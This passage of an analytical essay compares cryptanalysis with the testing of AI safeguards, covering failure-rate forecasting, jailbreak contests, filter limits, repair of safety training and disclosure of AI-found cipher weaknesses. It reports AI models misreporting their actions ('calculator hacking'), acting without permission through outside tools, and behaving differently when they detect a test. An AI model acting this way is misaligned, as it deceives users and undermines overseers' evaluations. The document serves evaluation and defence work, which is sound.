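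With plain sampling, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers would take about a million answers to measure reliably. Physicists and chemists have estimated the probabilities of rare events for decades, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adapting their methods. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapt a technique from physical simulation in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their program pauses partway through many answers, copies those that seem to be heading towards a failure and drops some of the others. It then adjusts the weights of the remaining answers so that the estimate is still correct on average.

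Still rarer failures are hard to estimate even in small models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in models with at most four layers. Some existing methods never found an input that triggered the event, so they estimated its probability as exactly zero. Among the better methods, the one that tended to overestimate did best when the scoring penalised a missed danger more heavily than a false alarm.

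OpenAI has compared its forecasts of failure rates with the rates observed after release. To make the forecasts, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with one model, had its unreleased successor write the next reply, and counted the failures. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that the rates would not change.

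The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real software, which engineers may be able to remove. The limit on sample size is harder to overcome, because a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

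### Attackers who choose their requests

None of these estimates covers an adaptive attacker. A failure rate is an average over requests from some source, and an attacker can send different ones. Even if the average is 0.1 per cent, a particular request could succeed every time, as long as it makes up no more than one in 1,000 requests in the tester's source. It might not appear in that source at all. More trials from the same source would make the average more precise but bring the tester no closer to the worst case. Cryptographers' claims cover the worst case because they let the attacker choose any plaintexts within a stated limit.

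The two fields also differ in how much success they allow an attacker. Carlini, in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, presents a comparison by David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia:

| Field | Attacker's chance of success that the field aims for | Chance at which the field calls a system broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| Computer systems | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
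| Machine learning | 2^-1 | 2^0 |

Cryptographers consider a system with a 128-bit key broken if an attacker can double the 2^-128 chance of guessing the key at the first try. In machine learning, the aim is to stop half of the attacks, and a defence counts as broken when all of them succeed. Carlini gives this difference as one of three reasons why machine learning may not even have reached the stage cryptography was at in the 1990s. He compares the field to cryptography before Claude Shannon, who gave the subject its mathematical foundations in the 1940s. Evans (2019), in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, repeats that comparison and asks whether researchers can define threat models for machine learning as precisely as cryptographers define theirs.

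The last row of the table is based on research on image classifiers, and some recent results look much better. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final version of Anthropic's filters, a rate of about 2^-18. In Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, or about 2^-8. But these rates are averages over all attempts, most of which used poor attacks. Someone who finds a good attack on a model can use it again, often with a high chance of success, whereas someone who correctly guesses one 128-bit key still has only a 2^-128 chance of guessing the next.

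### Cipher attacks that nobody can run

Cryptanalysts also work with probabilities. The attack on 14 rounds of LOKI89 relied on an estimated probability, and nobody at the time could have run it. But the estimate had a firmer basis than a model's failure rate, because the designers derived it by counting entries in a published table, and anyone who repeats the count will get the same answer.

The AES attack that Anthropic published in July 2026 is even further from a simple demonstration. It applies to seven of the ten rounds of AES with a 128-bit key, and improves a type of attack called meet-in-the-middle, in which the attacker computes a huge table of intermediate results in advance and then looks for matches with what the real key produces. At one stage, the earlier version had to try 256 possible values and look each one up. Claude Mythos Preview found a way to compute a fingerprint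 that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to guess the value. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other savings, and the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than before, depending on how one measures the running time.

It still takes about 2^89 operations and requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 plaintexts chosen by the attacker. At a trillion encryptions a second, encrypting them would take more than a trillion years. Another seven-round attack, which Fluri and colleagues list as the best known, takes 2^99 operations but only 2^97 plaintexts. Which attack is better depends on how a cryptographer weighs computation against data. Both leave the security margin at three rounds.

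Nobody can run the attack, so its correctness depends on a written argument. That is why two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to check what the model had found in about a week. Anthropic contrasts this with an attack that the same model found on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts, but the new one needs fewer than 2^30 and takes hours at most on a desktop computer. The researchers have not finished analysing the LEA attack, but they are much more confident in it because they can choose a random key and watch the program recover it, as with the small version of HAWK.

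Published security proofs can also be wrong. Fluri and colleagues report that an AI model found an error in the proof for KINDI, an encryption scheme from NIST's post-quantum competition. The proof was supposed to cover attackers who can submit ciphertexts of their choice for decryption. The model exposed the error by devising an attack that uses the scheme's responses to such ciphertexts.

A correct proof of security may also fail to cover some attacks. In 1995 Kaisa Nyberg and Lars Knudsen published KN-Cipher, one of the first ciphers with a proof of security against ordinary differential cryptanalysis. Two years later Knudsen and Thomas Jakobsen broke it with a higher-order form of the same method, which the proof did not cover. The attack used 512 chosen plaintexts and about 2^41 steps.

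Much of what cryptographers know about attacks consists of estimates, and some of their proofs turn out to be wrong or too narrow, so a contrast between cryptographers' proofs and AI testers' statistics is too simple. Cryptographers do have the advantage that a cipher stays the same while people argue about it. If two experts disagree about the seven-round attack, they can check it line by line or test parts of it on a smaller version, and a correction will be as permanent as the original result.

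### What people can prove about models

A single transcript can refute a claim that a model never does something, provided that the transcript is genuine and records the model's version and settings. Testing a claim about a failure rate takes more evidence. If a model fails at most 1 per cent of the time, as its developer claims, 1,000 random trials should produce no more than about ten failures on average, and the chance of 16 or more is less than 5 per cent. Outsiders can often reproduce a transcript exactly if they have the weights and the random seed. With a closed model, they may have to trust the tester once the company replaces that version.

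Researchers can also prove that certain attacks cannot succeed. Carlini's talk lists certified defences, which come with such proofs, among the few image-classifier defences that had not failed. Evans explains how to obtain an exact guarantee for a single image. The tester sets a limit on how far an attacker may alter the image, then translates the classifier into linear constraints. Many classifiers consist mostly of weighted sums, which are already linear, and of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For each unit, a variable that can be only 0 or 1 indicates whether the unit passes on its input or outputs zero. A solver then either finds an altered image within the limit that changes the classifier's answer or proves that none exists.

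This is as definite as any result about a cipher, and it covers adaptive attackers. But it applies only to one image and one measure of distance, and it guarantees only that the answer will not change, even if it is wrong. Such problems are intractable in general, although Evans notes that solvers can often handle them in practice. The approach is hard to apply to requests in ordinary language. A paraphrase may change every word and keep the meaning, so there is no obvious distance within which all requests should get the same treatment.

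Other theorems limit what a defender can achieve. Evans summarises several from 2018 about idealised sets of inputs, such as points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. In one, any classifier that makes some errors is vulnerable on more than half of all inputs once an attacker can move an input by more than a fairly small distance. Real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the theorem does not establish how robust a practical classifier can be.

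*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a limit on filters that check requests before a language model answers them. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is some language model, and some source of adversarial requests that can make it produce harmful answers, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, problems that are quick to set but take a chosen amount of computation to solve.

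The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a filter on requests can protect every language model while using less computation than the model. It does not show that every model has this weakness, and the paper concedes that the model in its proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that uses as much computation as the model. A developer can still claim that a particular filter protects a particular model, but would have to support that claim by testing.

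### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a cipher, a language model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, as Apollo's experiments with o3 showed. So 3,000 trials without a failure may show only how the model behaves when it detects those signs. More trials of the same kind would not help, because they would have the same bias.

To measure how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise tests, Williams and colleagues showed a separate copy of the model complete records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misjudged involved school assignments or users trying out what the model could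 do.

Unprompted reasoning about being tested was less common than recognising a test when asked. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was under evaluation in 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of cases, against 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Reasoning about how people were overseeing or scoring it, a broader category, appeared in 62 and 76 per cent of cases, against 0.12 per cent of real conversations. Williams and colleagues could count only what the model wrote down, so these figures would miss any unwritten reasoning of this kind.

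Their method of continuing real conversations removes most of the clues. On all three measures, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use. Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but their forecasts would be less accurate. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. A red team benefits less from this method because it looks for failures on requests that ordinary users rarely send.

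## After a successful attack: repair, withdraw, keep for research or adopt

After an attack refutes a claim about a design, its designers may repair or withdraw it, researchers may keep it to study, or an adopter may use it despite the fault. The amount of security lost does not by itself determine the outcome. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026), an article on the website PostQuantum, reports that an attack reduced the security of the signature scheme LESS by 12 to 24 bits. NIST dropped LESS in May 2026 but kept another candidate, SNOVA, even though one of its versions had lost 129 bits.

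### Repairing SNOVA

SNOVA's public key is a set of quadratic equations in many variables, and a signature is a solution that makes them equal values derived from the message. The signer knows a secret way to split the variables into two groups, "oil" and "vinegar", so that no equation multiplies two oil variables together. After the signer picks random vinegar values, the equations become linear and easy to solve. An attacker sees only a scrambled version and has to find the oil variables first. UOV, the original scheme of this kind, dates from 1999 and has very large public keys. SNOVA shrinks them by building its equations from small square blocks of numbers, but the blocks give attackers extra structure to exploit.

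Attackers soon exploited it. Yasuhiko Ikematsu and Rika Akiyama found that the versions with two-by-two blocks fell short of NIST's requirements. Tseng (2024) then announced the team's first repair in *Round 1 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*. It raised the number of vinegar variables from 28 to 37 in the lowest security category and made similar changes in two higher ones. Each variable takes two bytes, so the smallest signatures grew by only 18 bytes. Seven months later, Ward Beullens found weak keys in the versions with blocks two or three numbers wide. Three days after receiving his paper, Tseng (2024) advised against using those versions until the team had new ones.

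The next attack took longer to assess. Ran (2025), in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, announced a method against UOV and its relatives that works in number systems where any number added to itself gives zero. SNOVA used such a system, but there the general method produced false solutions. A team of seven cryptographers used SNOVA's blocks to remove them. At first they overestimated the damage:

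| Date | What the attackers reported |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | All of SNOVA's second-round versions are broken |
| February 2026 | The attack weakens 8 of the 11 versions |
| September 2026 | It breaks six, and is the best known attack on two more |

The first of these reports is *Exploiting SNOVA's Structure in the Wedge Product Attack* (Le, Bros and colleagues, 2025), the second is *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Le, 2026), and the third is the revised paper by Bros, Le and colleagues (2026). Wiggers, who keeps an independent list of attacks in *History*, also marks six versions as broken and two with a warning. If NIST had relied on the first report alone, it would have rejected versions that still meet their targets.

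The worst result concerned a version with five-by-five blocks, where the estimated work fell from 2^310 to 2^181. As Le pointed out, wide blocks make SNOVA's keys and signatures small, so the attack did the most harm to the kind of version that best provided the scheme's main advantage. The January 2024 repair also failed, since all three versions it produced, with the same numbers of variables, are among the six broken ones. Breaking the smallest takes about 2^103 gates, while NIST requires 2^143.

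The SNOVA team replied to Le the next day. It accepted the results, which matched its own analysis, and said that a few more vinegar variables would make the affected versions secure again. It also said that its preferred version, with four-by-four blocks, still withstood all the attacks it had considered. But Hiroki Furue and Ikematsu had just published another attack, which also affects UOV, and the team wanted more analysis of it before choosing new parameters. In April, *Reformulating the SNOVA Signature Scheme* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more general form of the scheme. This form allows number systems with an odd number of elements, which give smaller keys and may resist some of the attacks better.

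NIST still advanced SNOVA in May. *NIST Narrows the Field* quotes NIST as finding a "concerning history of cryptanalysis" and a design that had not yet "reached a stable form". The article gives three reasons for keeping the four schemes in the UOV family: nobody has broken the underlying construction, the schemes could offer smaller signatures than any other family of candidates, and NIST wants alternatives in case its existing standards fail. With the team's proposed new parameters, SNOVA's keys and signatures would both be smaller than those of FN-DSA, a compact scheme NIST has already chosen. Repairing LESS offered much smaller benefits because the scheme was slow, had large public keys and relied on a less studied problem.

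NIST could do this because advancing a candidate commits nobody to using it, and NIST does not expect to standardise any scheme in this family without a further round. An AI company that must decide within weeks whether to put a safeguard into a product has no such intermediate stage unless it creates one.

### When a change makes a new design

Repairs create a problem for attackers, who may spend months on a version that the designers then replace. NIST's *Evaluation Process* for its original post-quantum competition banned all changes during the first phase, partly to avoid "moving evaluation targets". Before the second phase, designers could make small changes for security or speed if they supplied a written justification, a new description and new code. NIST would refuse any change that it judged to affect the design enough to need a major re-evaluation, and it accepted changes only from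 a scheme's own designers.

The rules for the current third round are slightly looser. NIST's *Guidelines for tweaks for the Onramp Round 3 Candidates* (2026) gave teams until August 14 to submit changes, with a short document listing them. NIST still expected the changes to be minor, except where it had asked for more in its status report, and warned that significant ones "may signal that an algorithm is not mature enough". By October, NIST had posted SNOVA's third-round package.

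No formula separates a repair from a new design, but a practical test is whether the earlier analysis still applies. When SNOVA's designers add vinegar variables, cryptanalysts can put the larger numbers into the same formulas and work out how much computation each known attack would now need. Changing the number system is a bigger step. It may rule out one attack, but the old estimates may no longer hold, and someone has to look for attacks that work only in the new system. LOKI91's new key schedule likewise removed the old fault but introduced another, which Knudsen exploited.

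Attackers don't always have to start over after a repair. If only one part has changed, they can begin with that part and its connections to the rest. But the years the old version survived should no longer count as evidence that the changed part is sound.

### Keeping a broken design for study

3WISE is a clearer failure. In July 2023, Smith-Tone reported three faults in it, two of which the designer could have repaired. One was that the parameters were slightly too small. The other was that the scheme used a number system with only 17 elements. The scheme cubes numbers, and in that system raising a cube to the 11th power recovers the original number. That power is low enough for an attacker to reconstruct the reverse calculation from many examples. A larger number system would have prevented this.

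The third attack was much more serious. It recovered the hidden transformations themselves, in an average of 1.2 seconds on the versions meant for the lowest security category. The submitter agreed that 3WISE was insecure but preferred not to withdraw it, hoping that studying it would advance cryptanalysis. NIST did not include it among the 14 schemes in the second round.

The submitter's choice had some merit. A broken scheme with a full specification lets people practise on a real design, test new tools on a problem with a known answer, and find out which similar designs have the same fault. But 3WISE did not need a place in a competition for that, because its specification would have stayed public anyway. Keeping it there could also take analysts' limited time away from candidates that NIST might adopt, and some readers may assume that any scheme on an official list of candidates is good.

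A research object is a design that its makers keep public for study while advising against its use. Safety training methods suit this role well. Hossain and colleagues could compare newer methods with circuit breakers and TAR because the protected models were still available for download after outsiders had found their weaknesses. If the designers had removed the models, later researchers would have had to rebuild them and could not have been sure that the copies matched.

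For the arrangement to work, the label has to be distributed with the model. A useful label would identify the method and exact version, list the known attacks and their results, and specify who should not use the model and for what purposes. It should also give the evidence that would make the designers change their advice. The model itself should contain little dangerous knowledge, since people can ignore a label.

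### Why repairs to a model are less final

SNOVA's designers can calculate how many variables they need to resist a known attack. The developer of a safety training method usually repairs it by adding successful attacks to the training data, with the answers the model should have given, but cannot calculate how well the repair will generalise to other attacks. The model may learn to refuse the harmful request in any form, or it may learn only to recognise the wording or the trick, in which case a new trick will work as well as the old one did.

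A developer can check whether a repair works beyond the attacks used to make it by withholding some of the known attacks. Suppose a red team finds ten kinds of successful attack, and the developer trains the model on seven. If the retrained model resists every attack of those seven kinds but fails against half the attacks of the other three, it has mainly learned to spot familiar attacks. A good result on all ten kinds would be encouraging, but an attacker who studies the repaired model might still find an eleventh. The withheld attacks also lose most of their value as a test once the developer has used them to choose between versions of the repair.

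Retraining can also damage other behaviour, as it did in the second TAR model. So each retrained model needs the whole set of tests again, including those for usefulness and for harms unrelated to the repair.

Having people attack every new version takes a lot of work. Under the illustrative claim about 40 tasks, ten teams working 200 hours each would spend 2,000 hours on one version of a model, and 8,000 hours on four versions in a year. Developers can save some of this work by automatically replaying every attack that has succeeded and rejecting any version that fails. Passing the replay is a poor reason to approve a version, so people still have to attack any that pass.

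Filters are easier to repair. The developer can leave the model alone, run the old and new filters on the same recorded conversations, and see exactly which decisions changed. This is closer to what LOKI's designers did when they replaced one component at a time, though a new filter also needs new attackers. A developer might therefore sort changes by how much testing they require:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
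|---|---|
| A different threshold in a filter | Known attacks, and refusals of harmless requests |
| A retrained filter | The same, and new attacks on the filter |
| Further training of the model | Everything, including tests of unrelated harms and of usefulness |
| A different training method | Everything, after a new attack phase on the method itself |

### Two recent decisions by AI companies

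OpenAI withdrew its own model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned October release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported the decision in the Wall Street Journal on September 28, 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

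GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help, so a company that had tested only for ability would have seen only improvement. It is a good example of why a model's test record should not be carried over to its successor.

The decision shows that a developer can reject its own product shortly before release. It is weaker evidence that developers will do so reliably, because OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and judged the result itself. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and it released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). HAWK's designers also withdrew their own scheme, but after a published attack that anyone could check.

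On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This resembles NIST's approach to SNOVA in that the company neither abandons the models nor adopts them while a known weakness remains. Making release depend on a particular technique is a stronger commitment than a general promise to be careful. But almost any new filter improves on the old one in some test, so outsiders can judge whether a company has kept such a commitment only if it says beforehand which attackers the new filters must withstand, for how long, and how many harmless requests they may block.

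### Adopting an imperfect safeguard

A cipher usually has to protect its data alone, so cryptographers have good reason to reject one with a serious fault, but a safeguard for an AI system is often one of several. If two layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 100 gets past both. A company that waited for a perfect layer would give up that protection and might have nothing to replace it. If the company is going to release the model anyway, the fair comparison is with the same model without the safeguard.

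Independence is an optimistic assumption, however. If every attack that beats the first layer also beats the second, the second layer adds nothing and one in ten attacks still gets through. An adaptive attacker will look for attacks that beat both. Testers should therefore attack the whole system with and without the new layer. They would sometimes find that a layer adds very little, as Anthropic did with safety training in its first bounty.

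People also take more risks when they believe something protects them. Suppose a safeguard stops 80 per cent of harmful attempts, which leaves a fifth of the harm. If the company trusts the safeguard enough to release a model capable of five times as much harm, or to offer the same model to five times as many people who would misuse it, the benefit is gone. AOL and Netflix made this kind of mistake when they trusted anonymization and published user records.

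The two arguments are compatible because they apply to different decisions. A company can reasonably add a flawed safeguard to a product it would have released anyway. It needs much better evidence to use that safeguard to justify releasing something more dangerous or removing another safeguard. If the company recorded which of these it was doing and who approved it, false confidence would be easier to notice. It should also set a date to review the decision, since new attacks will appear.

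### Who could play NIST's part

NIST did not design SNOVA, and it employs people who can attack candidates themselves. Four of the seven cryptographers behind the SNOVA attack work there, and all four co-wrote the status report that sent SNOVA through to the third round (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators might judge a candidate too harshly to defend their own attack on it, but these evaluators kept SNOVA in the process even though their attack had weakened it.

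Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, so the companies may appoint auditors before the standards are known. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028, and is the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

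Auditors could do part of NIST's work by confirming that a company froze the model during the attack phase, gave attackers the access it had promised and reported every successful attack. They are less suited to deciding which of several companies' techniques is best, because an auditor who works for one company may never see the others' evidence. An auditor whom the company pays and can replace also has less freedom to reject the company's work than NIST has to reject a cipher. And a developer may release several models between annual audits, so audits are better suited to checking how a company tests its models than to approving each one.

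Government institutes are more independent. CAISI and the AI Security Institute have both worked on attack contests, and either could publish its judgement of a technique and explain its reasons, as NIST does after each round. For its judgement to have as much influence as NIST's, the institute would need enough staff to repeat important attacks, access that a company could not withdraw after a bad result, and a way to give the judgement practical effect. Governments could provide this by requiring approved techniques in the AI systems they buy.

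A competition closer to NIST's than the one at SaTML would need someone to adopt the result. The organiser could ask for training methods instead of finished models, and give every entrant the same few base models to train. Entrants would submit their code, data and trained weights, and anyone could attack the submissions. After each round the organiser would drop some methods, publish its reasons and allow small repairs to the rest. In the last round, the surviving methods would have to work on a much larger model, which attackers could examine on its owner's servers.

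Such a competition would probably attract academics, who already publish defences and attacks. Companies would be harder to recruit. They might not want to reveal methods that give them an advantage, and a method that won after three years might no longer suit the models they were building. The organiser could shorten the rounds, but would then have to rely more on AI attackers and less on people who need time to understand a design.

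### A checklist for adoption

The table is for deciding what to do with a technique, given the results of an attack phase. One match in the right-hand column is normally reason enough to keep the technique for research, or to use it only as an extra layer that no release decision depends on.

| Question | Ready for use | Should remain a research object |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | It names the model version, the attackers, the permitted failures and the permitted loss of usefulness | The designers claim only that models become safer, or changed the claim after seeing the results |
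| Who attacked it? | Several independent teams that knew the full method | Only the designers, or a fixed list of older attacks |
| How hard did they try? | The organiser reports hours, queries and spending, and new kinds of failure had become rare | Attackers were still finding new kinds of failure when time ran out |
| Who graded the answers? | People checked a sample and published the grader's error rates | One automatic grader that nobody checked |
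| Have repairs held? | The current version resists attacks withheld from the repair, and outsiders have attacked it since | Each repair stops only the attack that prompted it, or the design is still changing |
| Does it work at full size? | Tests on the model that people will use gave similar results | All the evidence comes from small prototypes |
| What does it add? | The whole system does measurably worse without it | Nobody has tested the system with and without it |
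| What happens if it fails? | Other layers limit the harm, and the developer can replace it quickly | It would be the only protection against serious harm, or nobody could recall it |
| Who decided? | Someone with no stake in the release reviewed the evidence and published the reasons | The developer alone judged the results and kept them secret |

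## Publishing an attack or withholding it

Someone who breaks a design has to decide whom to tell, how much to reveal and when. When nobody uses the design yet, cryptographers publish the whole attack. The decision is harder once people rely on it. In December 2026, two AI companies kept secret the weaknesses they had found in cryptography that protects the internet. People who attack released AI models face much the same choice about whether to publish.

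### Forms of disclosure

Full disclosure means publishing every detail of an attack immediately. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the affected party privately and publishes after a delay. A finder who withholds an attack sets no date for publishing the method, but may still tell a developer or a government, or announce that the attack exists.

Hall and colleagues describe how security researchers shared flaws on mailing lists in the late 1980s and 1990s. Critics worried that publishing flaws immediately would help criminals exploit them. Most researchers now favour first telling the people who can repair a flaw, but they still expect publication to follow. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives a company 90 days before publishing, since a company without a deadline has less reason to hurry.

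Publishing an attack on an unadopted cipher harms no users, because nobody has encrypted messages with it or relies on its signatures. Smith-Tone could therefore post his attack on 3WISE to a public mailing list. Keeping it secret would have wasted other cryptanalysts' time and might have led designers to copy a bad idea. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack weeks before publishing it, which gave them time to check the work but protected no users.

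Attack papers also help people who never meant to use the broken design. Hall and colleagues note that these papers can guide later research and show exactly what a system guarantees. If designers have stated which assumptions their security depends on and an attack disproves one, others can quickly drop any idea that relies on the same assumption.

### When people already rely on the system

Once a system is in use, publication helps attackers unless users can protect themselves first. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks, but replacing a weak cipher everywhere takes much longer. Replacement also does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes guidance in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later.

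Secrecy becomes less reliable the longer it has to last. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each month that a hostile attacker independently finds the same weakness. The chance rises to about 14 per cent over three months and 71 per cent over two years. At that rate, secrecy would probably last through a three-month software repair but not through a two-year change of cipher.

The decision to publish also depends on whether anyone can carry out the attack. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results about the lattice problems behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards, which companies are already adopting. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, was able to publish its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day because Anthropic had sent several of its members the results two weeks earlier. The group found that the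 main attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on these standards. The attack matters in theory because it means larger versions of the standards would add less protection against quantum computers than people had believed. Publishing it put nobody at immediate risk and let other researchers start trying to improve it.

### The December 2026 findings

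Two days later, the NSA and two other US federal bodies announced a different set of discoveries, saying that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the joint statement described no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA's own notice also used the phrase "significant threat".

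Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed on December 5 that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

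The companies gave only brief reasons for their approach, but there is a good case for withholding the methods. Users cannot patch a mathematical weakness, so they have to move to another algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, after bringing the date forward from several years out. Many organisations with less expertise will probably take longer, and a published method could expose them in the meantime. Other people with strong AI models might also improve the method. The companies say that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, but defenders have that time only while attackers lack the method.

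They also appealed to the principle behind public cryptanalysis, writing that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". In support they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, separates caution about disclosure from slowing research. She supports a careful process when a discovery threatens systems in use, because people need time to assess it and respond. But she argues that neither national borders nor a few laboratories can contain mathematical discoveries, so slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making them. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

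The December findings give her argument some support, since two companies found weaknesses separately. The companies have not said whether they found the same one, which would be stronger evidence. Her argument also implies a limit to secrecy, because if adversaries are likely to find a weakness anyway, withholding it only allows time to replace the affected systems.

*Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), from the little-known news site The Rupture Brief, objects that the companies used an argument for doing research to defend findings that outsiders cannot see. This is a fair criticism of their appeal to trust. Public attacks make a cipher more trustworthy because everyone learns which attacks failed and which succeeded. Only a few people learn the result of a secret attack or can check whether a similar system has the same weakness.

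Outsiders also cannot check that the attacks work, although they could with HAWK. The best outside confirmation in December came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and saw no immediate threat. This makes a false alarm unlikely, but cryptographers still cannot examine the argument or judge how far someone could extend it.

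Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He adds that if they spoke, they might lose access to further information about the most important event in their field. In its December 3 statement, NIST told organisations to move faster but named no algorithm.

Others tried to work out what had been withheld. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied the NSA's list of algorithms that operators should look for. Within hours he inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common kind of public-key cryptography, were probably much weaker than previously thought. He considered RSA a possible stopgap. Soghoian reports that the chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves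 and RSA were affected. Neither the government nor the two AI companies confirmed either view. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

Warning defenders without helping attackers is difficult, because attackers can use a list of what to replace to decide where to look. If Valsorda guessed correctly, expert attackers could have made the same inference, while ordinary operators were left with conflicting advice. Naming the algorithm would then have revealed little more to those attackers. Withholding the method is easier to justify than withholding the name, because an attacker who knows which algorithm is weak still has to work out how to break it.

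The companies could make their claims easier to check later by publishing a hash, or short fingerprint, of the full written attack now. When they released the document, anyone could confirm that it had existed on that date and had not changed since. If the attack can run on a smaller version of the algorithm, they could also solve a public challenge, as Saarinen did with the McEliece scheme. That would prove much more, but it would also reveal which algorithm is weak.

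### From secret results to restricted research

The US government may restrict AI-powered cryptography research itself as well as its publication. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such research at the NSA's request. The agency is considering whether to require security clearances and first access to significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

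OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role, saying that encryption is a special case because of its importance to national security. But the restrictions would slow the search for weaknesses as well as the release of results, which Goldwasser warned against. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. One of Reuters's sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

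The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It advises Americans on protecting their communications, but it also breaks other people's codes and could use a weakness that stays secret. An agency that didn't break codes would be a better judge of when to publish.

The two companies are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards may prevent some crimes, but they could also obstruct honest cryptanalysts, as earlier ones obstructed Fluri and colleagues.

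### How attacks on AI safety techniques differ

If no released model has the same weakness, publishing an attack on a new safety training method is as harmless as publishing an attack on a candidate cipher. But researchers often attack models that people already use.

An attack may also work on models that the researcher never tested, as CAISI found with AI agents. A researcher who tells only one developer may therefore leave other developers' models vulnerable, but a leak becomes more likely as more people learn of the attack.

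Coordinated disclosure works best when the developer can fix the flaw completely during the delay, which may be impossible for a language model. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce text from its training data, told OpenAI, and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They warned that blocking their attack would not fix the underlying problem, because the model would still have memorised the text. Publishing after a partial fix like this may help other attackers find a way around it.

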